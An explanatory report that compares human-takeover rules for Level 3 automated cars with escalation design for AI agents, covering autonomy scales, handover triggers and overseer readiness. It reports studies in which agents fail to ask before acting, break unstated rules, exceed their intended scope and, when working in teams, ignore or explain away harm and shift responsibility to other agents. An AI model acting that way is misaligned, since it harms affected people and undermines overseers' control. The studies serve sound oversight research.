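# Human fallback rules for conditionally autonomous vehicles and what they imply for AI agents

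## Conditional autonomy in cars and in AI agents

Under conditional autonomy, a system does a whole task alone within set limits, and a person takes over when asked. Vehicle rules have provided for this on motorways since 2021. While the car steers, brakes and keeps its distance, the driver may do something else, then takes the wheel again when the car signals. An AI agent is an AI system that pursues a goal over many steps by using tools such as a browser, a code editor or a payment account. Many agents similarly act alone until they reach something they cannot or may not do, and then turn to a person.

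The vehicle rules had to specify who must be ready to take over, how the car asks them to, how long it waits, what it does if nobody responds, and who is responsible for the result. Anyone who designs or regulates an AI agent faces the same questions, so the vehicle rules are a natural place to look for a model. But the two kinds of system also differ, including in the definition of the person who must be ready to take over.

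### Who watches, and who acts

SAE International, an engineering standards body, grades driving automation from Level 0 to Level 5 in its standard J3016. The middle levels differ in who watches the road and who acts when the system cannot continue.

At Level 2 the person does both. The car may steer and hold its speed for long stretches, but the driver supervises all the time. Under UN Regulation 171, which covers systems of this kind, the driver remains responsible for control of the vehicle throughout. At Level 4 the system does both. If it cannot go on, it brings the vehicle to a safe state without help, and nobody aboard needs to be able to drive.

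At Level 3, the system watches the road, and a person called the fallback user acts when the system reaches its limits. FAME's *DDT fallback-ready user* (2025), an entry in an EU-funded glossary, gives the SAE definition (DDT is the "dynamic driving task", the moment-to-moment work of driving). The fallback user must be qualified and able to operate the vehicle, and must be receptive to the system's requests to intervene and to evident vehicle failures, even without a request. Level 3 systems rely on such a person being available, but Level 4 and 5 systems do not.

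Drivers can look away from the road because the system has to detect trouble itself. The United Nations' *UN Regulation No. 157* (2023), which governs automated lane keeping on motorways, requires the active system to manage all situations, including its own failures, and to recognise for itself when it must give control back. But the system is approved to drive alone only under certain conditions, called its operational design domain, and outside them a person still has to finish the drive. That person is now a reserve driver rather than a supervisor, a job that is easier for most of the trip but harder when the system asks them to take over. They must also stay a little alert, because under the SAE's clause about evident failures a fallback user should notice a burst tyre whether or not a warning sounds.

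Rules differ on where the fallback user may be. The SAE definition and a 2021 Chinese terminology standard allow a remote fallback user, but the UN rules of 2026 do not. *Automated Driving Roles*, an online glossary that compares legal roles across countries, describes the UN fallback user as someone inside the vehicle, correctly seated, and in contact with the steering control before the system finishes switching off. China's new mandatory standard also places the fallback user in the vehicle. *Fallback user* (2023), from BSI, the United Kingdom's standards body, adds that the person must be able to step in within a period that suits whatever else they are doing. On UK roads that person will be a "user-in-charge", the legal name for someone in a position to control a self-driving vehicle but not controlling it.

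Location matters for the comparison with AI because an agent's overseer, the person who must answer its requests, is usually somewhere else and often busy with other work. The UN definition leaves out this arrangement.

### One handover on a motorway

The arrangement has seven parts: limits, readiness, a request, a waiting time, a safe stop, a record and a rule about responsibility. All seven can occur in an ordinary trip. FAME's *In-vehicle fallback-ready user* (2025) repeats an example from the SAE standard, in which a Level 3 feature is driving in congested traffic when it reaches emergency crews directing all traffic to the exit after a serious crash. Regulation 157 sets out the steps before and after this encounter.

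The driver must deliberately switch the system on. It becomes active only if the driver is seated, belted and available, the self-check finds no fault, the data recorder works, and the weather and road are suitable. The road must be closed to pedestrians and cyclists and have a physical barrier between opposing traffic. The car keeps checking these conditions while it drives, and if any of them lapses, it must normally begin handing back control at once.

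The driver starts a film on the dashboard screen. The emergency crews come into view some way ahead, and the situation is now beyond what the system can handle. The car issues a transition demand, a request that the person take over, using a visual signal plus a sound or vibration. The film stops automatically.

The car keeps driving during the transition period, which runs from the start of the demand to the moment by which the person should have taken control. It perhaps slows down, and the warnings grow stronger. When the driver looks up and takes hold of the wheel, sensors confirm that the driver's gaze or head is turned to the road or the mirrors, and then the system switches off. It is not allowed to switch to a lesser assistance mode that keeps the car moving by itself, which removes one obvious source of doubt about who is driving.

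If the driver had slept through all this, the car would have begun a minimum risk manoeuvre, an automatic procedure that slows the vehicle, turns on the hazard lights and stops it at the least dangerous spot it can reach, which may be its own lane. The car then stays there until someone moves it manually.

A control record logs who or what was in control and when that changed. In vehicles, it is called the Data Storage System for Automated Driving (DSSAD). Legal responsibility may shift along with control, but countries differ on how much of it shifts. The United Kingdom, for example, gives the user-in-charge partial immunity.

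### The main rules and where they stand

Five texts supply most of the vehicle law that bears on this arrangement. Only the first was fully in operation in early December 2026.

| Rule | Coverage | Dates | Status in early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| UN Regulation 157 | Automated lane keeping on motorway-type roads | In force 22 January 2021, up to 60 km/h; extended to 130 km/h from 4 January 2023 | In force for 57 parties |
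| UN Regulation 185 | Automated driving systems generally | Vote on 24 June 2026; notice to governments on 30 July 2026 | Draft, with the objection period still open |
| Global Technical Regulation 26 | Same technical requirements as Regulation 185 | Vote on 24 June 2026 | Agreed, but without direct legal effect |
| UK Automated Vehicles Act 2024 | Authorisation of self-driving vehicles and the duties around them | Enacted 2024 | Main authorisation regime not yet commenced |
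| China's GB 44721-2026 | Level 3 and Level 4 systems in passenger and goods vehicles, except automatic parking | Published 30 July 2026; in force 1 July 2027 | Published, mandatory from July 2027 |

The United Nations treaty register gives the parties and the starting date for Regulation 157, and has listed amendments nearly every year since.

The word "adopted" means different things in news reports about Regulation 185 and in treaty law. In June 2026 the World Forum for Harmonization of Vehicle Regulations, the UN body in Geneva that prepares these texts, voted for identical rules under two treaties, from 1958 and 1998. More than half of the 62 parties to the 1958 treaty took part and agreed unanimously, according to CTV News' *First global rules adopted for self-driving cars*. Under that treaty, a vehicle approved in one country can be sold in the others without further checks. The United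 States, Canada and China belong only to the 1998 treaty, which has no such mutual recognition, and were among the 13 countries that voted to add the rules to it.

Under the 1958 treaty, the vote is followed by a six-month objection period. The United Nations (2026) formally notified the parties that Regulation 185 will count as adopted unless more than one-fifth of them object in that time. The period runs from the date of the notification, 30 July, so it ends around the end of January 2027. Blocking the text would take objections from 13 of the 62 parties, which looks unlikely after a unanimous vote. If the objections fall short, the regulation enters into force on the day of its adoption. This is consistent with the January 2027 date that a UN official gave at the time of the vote. However, UN News' *New global rules clear the road for driverless vehicles* reported in June that the rules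 would take effect in roughly a month, which does not match this timetable.

Global Technical Regulation 26 is designed to work more slowly. A country that has signed the 1998 treaty should start its own process to adopt some or all of the text, according to the *Notice and Request for Comment* (2026) from NHTSA, the US road safety regulator. If the country finds that it cannot, it sends a written explanation. Both 2026 texts will probably change before long. *Chinese Automated Driving Standards* (2026), a running list of legal developments, records a November proposal from seven governments and blocs for at least two rounds of amendments, with the last drafts due by January 2029.

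*Automated Driving Roles* lists the United Kingdom's 2024 Act as law but its full authorisation regime as not yet in force. China's standard makes a recommended 2024 text mandatory for market access. SESEC's *China Issues First Mandatory Standard for L3/L4 Automated Driving System*, a briefing for European companies, notes that the standard requires Level 3 systems to monitor whether the driver is ready to resume control, and that it distinguishes Level 3 from Level 4 more sharply than the UN text it otherwise follows.

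*The UN GTR for ADS*, a summary by the supplier Autocrypt, explains that the UN text sorts automated driving features into two types. An ADSF-1 feature needs a fallback user. It must verify that the person is ready before it transfers control, and if the person is unavailable or doesn't respond, it must bring the vehicle to a mitigated risk condition, meaning a safe and controlled state. An ADSF-2 feature is designed to work without a fallback user. ADSF-1 corresponds roughly to SAE Level 3, and ADSF-2 to Levels 4 and 5.

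The labels apply to features. A car with an ADSF-2 feature may still have people in it, but its safety plan does not rely on them. SAE pressed this point while the text was still in draft. Its April proposal, summarised in GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS guidance and interpretation* (2026), corrected wording that implied different standards for the final stop depending on whether a fallback user was present. Under the proposal, both types of feature must aim to stop in a safe place that complies with traffic rules once the vehicle has left its operating limits.

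### How AI agents turn to a person

Definitions of an AI agent vary. *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents* (Feng, McDonald and Zhang, 2025) defines one broadly, as a software system that includes one or more AI models, operates within an environment and takes actions in it. This includes a chatbot that fetches a single web page. The handover problem is more serious for agents that work through long tasks with real accounts and files. Even these agents are not usually fully autonomous, and *Defining AI Agents* (2026), a compendium of definitions and scales, notes that most AI agents are not.

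An escalation is an agent's request that a person decide, approve or take over. Common forms are a permission prompt, a clarifying question and a paused task. Feng and colleagues illustrate all three with a hypothetical assignment, a report on how generative AI has affected the US economy since ChatGPT came out in 2022. The user can list in advance which actions need approval, and the agent stops for approval before each one. It may ask which part of the literature to examine more closely. If it reaches a login page or a tool that needs a password-like key, it may pause that step until the user supplies the credentials. If the user has no key, the agent in their example changes its analysis to avoid the tool.

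A car's transition demand hands the whole driving task to the person and ends the automated period, whereas an agent's escalation usually hands over one decision, after which the agent carries on. An overseer who clicks "approve" has not taken over the task, and in some designs the user can't take it over, only send messages and pause the work. The UN text defines every user of an automated vehicle as human, but Feng and colleagues define a user as whoever makes the initial request, human or AI. One agent can therefore answer another agent's escalation, with no person involved at that step.

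### Grading an agent's autonomy

Feng and colleagues grade agents on a five-level scale according to the user's role. At Level 1 the user is an operator, who plans and does the work while the agent offers help, such as suggested search terms. At Level 2 the user is a collaborator, who divides the tasks with the agent and can take over its share at any time. At Level 3 the user is a consultant, whom the agent asks for preferences and direction as it leads the work. At Level 4 the user is an approver, whom the agent contacts only when it is blocked, for example by a failure, a missing password or a consequential action that needs approval. At Level 5 the user is an observer with an activity log and an emergency off-switch. Among the products available in mid-2025, Feng and colleagues place OpenAI's browser agent Operator at Level 2 and "copilot" assistants at Level 1.

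The levels on the agent scale do not match the SAE levels. Conditional autonomy is Level 3 for a car, but the closest agent level is Level 4, where the user acts as an approver. Level 3 on the agent scale, where the agent regularly consults the user, has no close equivalent in driving.

The paper's central claim is that autonomy is a design decision, separate from capability. A very capable agent can have a low level of autonomy if its developer makes it check with the user before each action, and a simple one can run unattended on a narrow job. *Defining AI Agents* also covers a 2023 scale by Morris and colleagues, who instead expect higher levels of autonomy to arrive as AI becomes more capable and general. The two scales' labels are also easy to confuse, because "consultant" means the AI, which waits for a human to call on it, in Morris and colleagues' scale, but the human in Feng and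 colleagues' scale.

Treating autonomy as a design choice is more useful for writing rules, because a regulator can limit a design choice. If autonomy simply followed from capability, a regulator could do little except measure it. The SAE levels rest on a similar idea, since a Level 2 car and a Level 3 car may steer equally well but differ in what the manufacturer has committed to handling.

Verifying that an agent behaves at its stated level is harder. Feng and colleagues propose an "assisted evaluation", in which the agent first attempts a set of tasks alone. If it falls short of a chosen success rate, a standby user gives approvals in the next round, then advice, then more help, until the agent passes. The amount of help it needed determines its level. The weakness of this method is that it makes the level depend on capability again. An agent that never asks for help and often fails would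 be rated less autonomous than it is in use, yet it may be the one a regulator should worry about most.

*TrustX Agent Risk Classification Framework (ARC)* (2026), a method for sorting a company's own agents by risk, adopts the five levels unchanged and cites the SAE levels as proof that such a scale can serve as a basis for regulation. *Assurance-Conditioned Continuous Authorization for Autonomous AI Agents* (2026) instead uses its own scale, from A0 to A4, which separates what an agent may take part in from how independently it may proceed. An A1 agent can only analyse and propose. At A2 it may carry out a consequential action, but only after human approval or equivalent outside confirmation. At A3 it acts alone within what the paper calls a bounded authority envelope, which resembles a car's operating limits, and at A4 it can also delegate authority to other agents. A drafter could put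 the boundary between A2 and A3 in writing, because it depends on whether the agent needs outside confirmation before it acts.

Both scales describe when a person becomes involved, but their level definitions do not specify how long an agent must wait for an answer. They also do not provide for a safe stop, the agent's counterpart of the minimum risk manoeuvre, if no answer comes.

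## Setting the limits of independent action and the triggers for a handover

Before a system can hand a task back, someone has to decide where it may act alone and what should make it stop and ask. Regulation 157 covers much of both with the seven activation conditions in paragraph 6.2.3, which also normally trigger a transition demand if they lapse. The right-hand column below lists what a deployer could require before an AI agent starts work.

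| Condition in Regulation 157 | Possible counterpart for an AI agent |
|---|---|
| Driver seated and belted | A named overseer is on duty |
| Driver available to take over | The overseer has recently shown that they can respond |
| No failure that affects safe operation or function | Tools and connections work |
| System self-check passed | The agent passes a short test of its tools and permissions |
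| Control record working | The action log is recording |
| Weather and infrastructure suitable | The task and its data are of a kind the deployer has approved |
| Road closed to pedestrians and cyclists, with a barrier between directions | The agent's account cannot reach anything outside the task |

The first five rows concern the person, the machine and the record, and they apply to agents fairly easily. A deployer can configure an agent not to start while its log is down or nobody is on duty. The last two are harder to apply because they depend on the surroundings.

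Speed is also limited. The manufacturer declares a top speed that the forward sensors can support, up to 130 km/h, and the system has to drive more slowly in poor conditions. Above 60 km/h, the United Nations text permits the system only if it can change lanes during a minimum risk manoeuvre, for example to reach the hard shoulder. In effect, the system may drive faster if it can stop more safely. A deployer could apply the same principle to an agent by allowing larger payments only where the bank can recall them.

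### Planned events, unplanned events and failures

Regulation 157 has three main classes of trigger for demanding that the driver take over. A planned event is known in advance, such as reaching the exit where the route leaves the motorway. The system must issue the demand early enough for the car to stop before that point if the driver doesn't respond. An unplanned event only becomes known during the trip, and the system must issue the demand as soon as it detects the event. The regulation's examples are roadworks, bad weather, approaching emergency vehicles, missing lane markings and a load that falls from a truck. The third class is failure, where any fault that affects the system's ability to meet the regulation triggers an immediate demand.

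A few triggers fall outside these classes. The driver can set off a transition demand by pressing a pedal firmly enough or switching on the indicator, and the car must issue one after a collision that requires a response under traffic law.

When a crash is imminent, though, and only braking at 5 m/s² or harder would prevent it, the system performs an emergency manoeuvre itself, because the person may not have time to answer a request. The system continues to operate afterwards. An agent that notices a runaway process deleting files should likewise stop the process first and report afterwards, provided it has the authority to do so.

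These triggers are all changes in the road, the machine or the person, rather than particular manoeuvres. A car that can change lanes does so without the person's permission. Agents are different because two actions a second apart may have very different consequences, and pausing before the more serious one usually causes little disruption.

### A fixed list or a general duty

Paragraph 5.4.1 requires the system to recognise every situation in which it needs to give control back. It separately requires the manufacturer to declare the types of situation in which the system will do so. The declared list goes into the documents that the approval body examines.

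A list is easy to audit because an assessor can stage each situation on a test track and see whether the demand appears. But the list contains only situations that somebody thought of. The definition of an unplanned event has this gap too, since it covers events that are unknown in advance but that the drafters assume are very likely to happen. A flock of sheep on the carriageway does not fit that description. The general duty does cover it, so a manufacturer would find it hard to excuse a missed handover on the grounds that sheep were not listed.

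The system can fulfil a general duty only if it can recognise when a situation is beyond its abilities. Regulation 157 makes a small part of this ability measurable. For instance, the self-check must confirm that, since the car started, the sensors have detected at least one object as far away as the declared detection range. This would reveal a dirty or misaligned sensor, but not a system that detects sheep and misclassifies them as bushes.

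The 2026 UN rules depend more heavily on the manufacturer's account of the limits. They cover many kinds of vehicle and road, so they could hardly fix one set of conditions for all. The draft guidance describes a feature's operating limits as attributes with values; rainfall could be an attribute, for example, and a maximum rate its value. WMG, an engineering group at the University of Warwick, has proposed clarifying that values, as well as attributes, can depend on each other (GlobalAutoRegs, 2026). For example, a car might be allowed to travel at 130 km/h in dry weather but only 80 km/h in rain.

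A European Commission proposal in the same collection would let assessors run confirmatory tests inside the limits, at their boundary and outside them. The boundary tests matter most for a fallback rule, because they show whether the feature detects that it is about to leave the conditions it was built for. However, the working group left a common vocabulary for operating limits to future work, so two manufacturers may describe the same limits in different terms, which makes the limits harder to compare.

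GlobalAutoRegs' *Draft Guidance and Interpretation Document for the ADS Regulations* (2026) records that the new rules rely less on fixed pass/fail tests than on the manufacturer's safety management, its monitoring of cars in use and a safety case. A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that the feature is safe. Assessors have to judge whether the argument leaves anything out, which takes more skill than checking a list. The guidance meant to help them is unfinished, and the World Forum may adopt it in March 2027.

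In the draft guidance, instructions from someone outside the car can lead to a handover. Under a British proposal, the system must have a strategy for detecting and responding to instructions from police and other road safety agents, such as an order to pull over or avoid a road. A feature with a fallback user may respond by handing over control. Recognizing genuine instructions is harder for an AI agent, because anybody can write an email that claims to come from a bank's fraud department.

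### Limits for an agent without a motorway

A lot of an automated car's safety on a motorway comes from the road rather than its software. Fences and barriers keep out of the car's path pedestrians, cyclists and oncoming traffic, which are among the hardest things for an automated system to handle. Engineers can inspect the road, and it is much the same for every car that uses it.

A general AI agent isn't confined to a defined setting, as a conditionally autonomous vehicle is. It can use the same email tool to send a lunch invitation or accept a contract, and it can use a command line to do nearly anything its account permits. Whether an action is dangerous often depends on its meaning, which no sensor measures.

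Deployers can build partial substitutes from four kinds of limit. They can give the agent only the tools it needs, give it its own account with narrow permissions, cap its spending per payment and per day, and restrict which data it may read and where it may send that data. These limits resemble the "bounded authority envelope" of the A0 to A4 scale. Their advantage over instructions in a prompt is that the bank or the operating system enforces them, so they hold even when the agent has misunderstood its task.

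An agent with narrow account permissions still needs triggers for a handover. A motorway's fences limit both where a car can go and what it will meet, but permissions limit only what the agent can do. Strangers can still send messages to its inbox and put text on the web pages it reads. Permissions also change whenever somebody connects a new service, and a series of actions that are each within the limits can add up to something nobody would have approved.

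### Action, uncertainty and failure

An agent's handover triggers fall into three groups. Some depend on the action itself, if it is irreversible, costly or outside the agent's authority. Some depend on uncertainty, as when an instruction has two plausible readings. The rest depend on failure, such as a missing file or a tool error. The test tasks in *AppWorld-UL* (2026), a benchmark of agents working in simulated everyday apps, divide in roughly the same way into goals that need confirmation, underspecified goals and infeasible goals. In one task the agent has to forward an email to an address that does not exist, and in another it must find out which of two workout notes to attach.

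Action triggers are the easiest to enforce, because ordinary software can compare an amount or a recipient with a rule. Many failures are just as visible. Uncertainty is different, since the agent usually has to report it. *Act or Escalate?* (2026) treats the decision as a comparison between the cost of a wrong action, *c_w*, and the labour cost of escalating, *c_ℓ*. If the agent's decision is wrong with probability *p*, acting costs *p* × *c_w* on average. Assuming the person who answers gets it right, the agent should escalate whenever

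*p* > *c_ℓ* / *c_w*.

When mistakes are expensive, a fixed limit on how much an agent can pay without asking is safer than a confidence threshold. Suppose a check costs $5 of somebody's time and a wrong payment costs $5,000. The agent should then ask for a check whenever its chance of being wrong exceeds 0.1%. It would have to tell a risk of one in a thousand from one in two thousand, and its estimate of its own reliability is unlikely to be that precise. *Act or Escalate?* found that overconfident models go ahead with decisions they should pass on, that underconfident models escalate decisions they could handle, and that the pattern varies from model to model.

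People can also start a handover, as a driver does by pressing the brake. *Agentic AI and Human-in-the-Loop Interventions* (2026) reports a field experiment in customer service at the Chinese retailer Alibaba. When an algorithm escalated a chat because the question was beyond the AI agent's abilities, the chat took 19.1% longer than comparable chats that people handled from the start, and customer ratings fell by 0.858 points. When staff chose to step in, chats took 9.5% longer and ratings fell less. Staff may have picked easier chats, so the difference doesn't prove that they time their interventions better, but it is still a reason to let overseers intervene without waiting for the agent to escalate.

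### Whether agents ask when they should

A general duty to escalate might be enough if agents reliably recognised their own limits. Several 2026 studies tested whether they do, and agents performed poorly, both failing to escalate when they should and escalating when they did not need to.

In *HiL-Bench (Human-in-Loop Benchmark)*, Trinh, Elfeki and colleagues (2026) removed or obscured three to five essential facts in each of 300 software and database tasks, creating 1,131 "blockers" in total. In one database task, the agent had to count "quick pit stops" without a definition of "quick". Most blockers became apparent only after the agent had started work. The agent could ask questions of a simulated human, an AI model that gave the missing fact if the question addressed a blocker and otherwise replied that the question was irrelevant.

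This design measures both kinds of error. Recall is the share of blockers that the agent resolved by asking, and the rest are missed escalations. Precision is the share of its questions that addressed a blocker, and the remainder approximates the needless ones. The benchmark combines the two in a harmonic mean, so agents that ask about everything score low. For example, an agent that resolves four of five blockers by asking 50 questions scores only 14.5%. In the table, a task counts as passed if one of three attempts succeeded.

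| Model and task type | Passed with full information | Passed when it had to ask | Blockers missed | Questions off target |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.3-Codex, database | 86.0% | 5.3% | 86.0% | 44.7% |
| GPT-5.4, database | 86.0% | 17.3% | 77.3% | 45.7% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro, database | 88.7% | 35.3% | 40.8% | 64.4% |
| Claude Opus 4.6, database | 90.7% | 39.3% | 38.8% | 45.7% |
| GPT-5.3-Codex, software | 67.3% | 2.0% | 76.5% | 43.5% |
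| GPT-5.4, software | 67.3% | 1.3% | 73.0% | 47.7% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro, software | 84.7% | 5.3% | 63.8% | 52.5% |
| Claude Opus 4.6, software | 69.1% | 9.4% | 65.4% | 73.7% |

The pass rates understate how well the agents did, because an agent that resolves three of four blockers still fails the task. The simulated human also rejected any question that did not match a registered blocker, including sensible ones. Even so, every model missed more than a third of the blockers overall and most of them on software tasks. Trinh and colleagues also trained a smaller model using reinforcement learning with a reward for well-aimed questions. It then asked better questions and passed more tasks, including in the domain it had not trained on.

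Newer models have replaced the ones in that table, but *AM-Bench* (Huang, Li and colleagues, October 2026) found a related problem in later models. The study used seven versions of each of 48 tasks. One version was complete, and the other six left the goal, the context or the constraints either ambiguous or missing. The researchers ran five models, including GPT-5.6 Sol, in each of four harnesses (the software that supplies a model with context and runs its tools), for a total of 20,160 runs.

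When the instructions stated the constraints, agents obeyed them in 98.7% of runs. When the constraints were missing, compliance fell to 4.7%, while the share of tasks completed hardly changed, from 77.0% to 77.5%. Every run that completed the task broke at least one unstated rule. This result is less damning than it sounds because agents can't obey rules they have never seen, and the test environments contained tools that led straight to protected information. The agents could have asked for clarification, but few did. Huang and colleagues estimated that full answers to every such request would have raised success by only 3.2 percentage points when constraints were missing, compared with 24.1 points when goals were missing.

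The difference probably arises because an agent without a goal gets stuck and asks, while an agent that lacks a prohibition can carry on without asking. So uncertainty is a particularly weak trigger for questions of authority, where a rule most needs a trigger that works. The 98.7% figure also supports writing the limits down, since these agents mostly obeyed the limits they were told about.

*Coding Agents Are Guessing* (2026) gave coding agents vague instructions for operating software systems and found that they were barely more careful when an action could do more damage. Agents went beyond the intended scope in 60 to 77% of cases involving controls that many services share, such as those for deployment and traffic. The study recommends keeping a person involved when agents use these shared controls. It also recommends naming the exact resource in every instruction, because agents coped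 with vague wording when only one target was possible.

How often a model asks questions can also depend on the product around it. In that study, Codex-5.1-mini asked a question in 31.8% of runs in its maker's own harness and in 10.5% in another, where it tended to stop and do a silent trial run instead. Huang and colleagues found a similar spread, with one harness averaging 26.6% and the other three between 8.5% and 10.7%. A regulator that tested only the model would miss this difference. The duty to show that escalation works has to cover the combination of model and harness that a deployer uses, much as vehicle approval covers the whole car.

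### Agents that work in teams

Many products now divide a task among several agents. This creates another way to miss an escalation, because an agent may see the problem and treat it as somebody else's. *Aligning AI Teams* (Srinivasan, Matthews and colleagues, 2026) compared single agents with teams running on the same model. In one task, both had to build a program that decides which intensive care patients to treat for sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. No program could meet both the safety goal of catching at least 95% of cases and the business goal of keeping the average cost under $1,000 per patient.

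The team had one manager and eight coders, each with its own part of the program. With Anthropic's Mythos Preview model, the team's program had a sepsis detection rate about 59 percentage points lower than the single agent's program. The gap was 36 points for Claude Opus 4.7 and about 1 point for Claude Sonnet 4.6. Agents in teams were less likely to test the finished program on real data, so they often didn't see the harm. When they did see it, they were more likely to ignore it, explain it away or pass responsibility to another agent.

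One remedy was an escalation rule that required coders to take any safety concern to the manager, who would decide what to do. The rule did not close the gap. A duty to report may not be enough, because a coder that never runs the whole program has nothing to report. It worked much better to make one coder responsible for the safety of the whole program, with permission to change any file. The most reliable arrangement combined this safety lead with a written safety specification from the manager.

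Srinivasan and colleagues, who tested only Anthropic's models, then estimated statistically that three behaviours accounted for 84% of the single agent's advantage: testing the program, discovering harm and trying to fix it. The result was less clear in a second task, a news recommender, where Mythos Preview's gap was only 3 points and the behaviours explained less of the difference. Regulation 157 avoids the problem with teams by giving the system as a whole the duty to recognise a handover. A rule for agent teams could do the same, and require the deployer to name one agent or person to check the combined result.

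### A trigger list for an agent that pays invoices

Suppose a company uses an agent to pay its suppliers. The agent has its own bank login, which can make payments but cannot change supplier records. The company might start with this list.

| The agent must escalate when | Kind of trigger | What detects it |
|---|---|---|
| A payment exceeds $5,000, or the day's total exceeds $20,000 | Action (costly) | The bank |
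| The payee is new, or its bank details have changed | Action (outside authority) | Payment software |
| The bank could not recall the payment | Action (irreversible) | Payment software |
| The invoice differs from the purchase order by more than 2% | Uncertainty | Payment software |
| The purpose of the invoice is unclear | Uncertainty | The agent |
| The accounts system, bank connection or log stops working | Failure | Monitoring software |
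| The supplier's contract is about to expire | Planned event | A calendar |

Only one row depends on the agent's judgement, so the list can catch a fraud that the agent misses. For example, a fraudster might break into a supplier's mailbox and send an invoice for $3,800 with a note about a new bank account. The invoice matches a real purchase order, and the amount is well under the limit. The agent may find the note convincing, but the payment software holds the payment because the account number has changed. Someone in accounts then calls the supplier on the phone number already on file.

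Suppose a consultancy that normally bills once a month sends nine invoices for $4,900 each within two weeks. The same manager raised the purchase orders for all nine. The invoices total $44,100, but no trigger fires, because each invoice matches its purchase order, no payment exceeds $5,000, and no day's total reaches $20,000. An experienced clerk would probably find this odd and ask about it. An agent under a general duty to escalate might also ask if it looked at the invoices together, but the studies above give little reason to count on that.

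The company can add a monthly limit per supplier once it discovers the problem. This limit will catch the same scheme next time, but not a manager who spreads the orders over three consultancies. So it makes sense to keep the general duty in the agent's instructions and have a person check a random sample of the payments that no trigger stopped.

The list can also trigger too many handovers. If delivery charges regularly push invoices more than 2% above the order, the accounts department will receive many pointless requests. *Collaborative Human-Agent Protocol (CHAP)* (2026), a proposed standard for work shared between people and agents, has the agent label each escalation with a reason, such as insufficient evidence, a policy conflict or an authority boundary. It treats a high rate of escalation as a sign of missing tools, unclear policies or badly set limits. With those labels, the company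 could see that most requests come from the 2% rule and relax it for delivery charges, while keeping the rule on changed bank details.

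## Making sure the human is able to take over

An escalation is only useful if the person who receives it can deal with it. In the invoice example, the payment software holds every payment to a changed bank account, but this protects the company only if someone in accounts is at their desk, knows how to verify a supplier and isn't rushing through a long queue of requests. Under Regulation 157, the car must keep checking that the driver could take over, rather than relying on drivers to judge their own readiness, and must start to hand back control when a check fails.

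### The checks in Regulation 157

The simplest checks require the system to issue a transition demand if the driver is out of the seat for more than one second or unbuckles the seat belt.

A driver who has fainted is still seated and belted, so the system must also check for signs that the driver is available. The United Nations text gives examples: blinking, eye closure, conscious movement of the head or body, and use of a control reserved for the driver. At least two signs must each have indicated within the last 30 seconds that the driver is available. If they haven't, or if the system can no longer monitor two signs, it must immediately give a distinctive warning. If the driver doesn't respond, the system must issue a transition demand within 15 seconds of the warning's start.

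Manufacturers choose which signs to use and must give the approval body evidence for their choice. They can set stricter criteria than the regulation does, because it lets the system treat the driver as unavailable at any time. Requiring two signs reduces the risk of a false reading. A sleeping driver's head may roll as the car moves, and a sensor could register this as conscious movement, but a camera could detect that the driver's eyes are closed.

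When a takeover demand starts, a film playing on the dashboard has to stop. This rule covers only the car's own displays, so a driver with a novel or a phone has to put it down on their own.

### How long an unresponsive driver can go unnoticed

Suppose a driver faints just after the sensors have detected two signs that the driver is available. The car is travelling at 130 km/h, or 36.1 metres per second, the top speed the regulation allows.

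| Time since the last signs | Event | Distance travelled |
|---|---|---|
| 30 seconds | Latest start of the warning | 1.1 km |
| 45 seconds | Latest start of the transition demand | 1.6 km |
| 55 seconds | Earliest start of the safe stop, if the demand came at 45 seconds | 2.0 km |

The last row adds 10 seconds, the shortest time normally allowed between a demand and a minimum risk manoeuvre, so the stop may begin later than the table shows. But a car whose camera detects closed eyes may react much sooner. If the driver climbs out of the seat, the demand follows after about a second and the stop can begin after about 11 seconds, or 400 metres.

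If nobody is able to take over for two kilometres, the system is still driving within the conditions its approval covers. The danger arises if the system needs the person during that time. Even then, the car would issue a demand, get no response and begin to stop. So the availability check does not have to catch every lapse immediately, but it does have to limit how long the car carries on without the reserve driver its approval assumes.

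A deployer could use the same structure for an agent, with different numbers. If the overseer had shown no sign of being available for a set time, the agent would issue a warning and then pause. The right time limit depends on what the agent can do in the meantime. If the invoice agent makes a payment every two minutes and checks on its overseer every four hours, it could make 120 payments after the overseer has gone home ill. The $20,000 daily limit caps the damage, so the company can accept a longer interval between checks.

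### Available, attentive and engaged

Regulation 157 separates being available from being attentive. Under paragraph 6.1.3, a driver who is absorbed in a film is available as long as they could respond to a transition demand. Paragraph 6.3.1.1 defines attentiveness, which the system checks when the driver takes hold of the wheel after a demand. The driver counts as attentive if they are looking mainly at the road ahead, if they are looking at the mirrors, or if their head is turned mainly towards the driving task. The Scottish Law Commission's work on automated vehicles similarly separates monitoring, which the person does not need to do, from receptivity to a transition demand.

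Neither test measures whether the driver understands the situation. The European Transport Safety Council's *UN endorsement of new assisted driving rules* makes this objection to the rules for driver assistance systems. A driver can look at the road while thinking about something else, and current eye-tracking technology can't detect this. Unlike Level 3 systems, assistance systems need constant supervision, but the objection applies at least as strongly to Level 3, because a driver who has just looked up from a film has not seen how the surrounding traffic developed.

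Under the 2026 UN rules, the person who takes over must be "suitably engaged". According to GlobalAutoRegs, Canada, Finland, the Netherlands, Norway and ETSC proposed changes to this test in October. Instead of touching the steering wheel, the person would have to be in a physical position to operate the controls. They would also need to have responded appropriately to the transition. Their gaze could move between several areas that matter for driving, whereas the current text refers to a single area. The proposal would loosen the test in some respects and tighten it in others. The required response is probably the most useful addition, since it depends on what the person does as well as where they look.

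The same group proposed that the car suspend other activities as soon as the handover procedure starts. This would apply to activities that the car provides or enables, and that it permits only because it is driving, so a film would stop but music and navigation would not. The car could also tell the person to get ready without starting the procedure. It would then give up control gradually, and take some back if the vehicle responded unsafely. If the person was still not suitably engaged when the time ran out, the car would abandon the handover and bring itself to a mitigated risk condition. Governments may reject these proposals.

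A click on "approve" is weak evidence that the overseer checked the action, just as a hand on the wheel is weak evidence that the driver is paying attention. A better confirmation would require information that the overseer could get only by doing the check. For example, before releasing a payment to a changed account, a clerk could have to type the last four digits of the account number as the supplier read them out over the phone.

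### Why readiness fades

Lisanne Bainbridge described the underlying problem in "Ironies of Automation" (1983). As Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi summarise it in *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (2026), the more an automated system can do, the more its operator loses skills and awareness of the situation. The operator is then least prepared to intervene when it matters most. A break or a change of task may restore operators' attention, but they need practice to keep their skills.

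Drivers have some protection against losing their skills because Regulation 157 confines automated driving to motorway-type roads, and they still drive themselves everywhere else. Office workers may not have this protection. A clerk whose agent handles every routine invoice might not process one by hand for months, and a new clerk might never have done so. Mitchell and colleagues particularly worry about newcomers, because people who learn a job with AI may never acquire the knowledge they need to oversee it.

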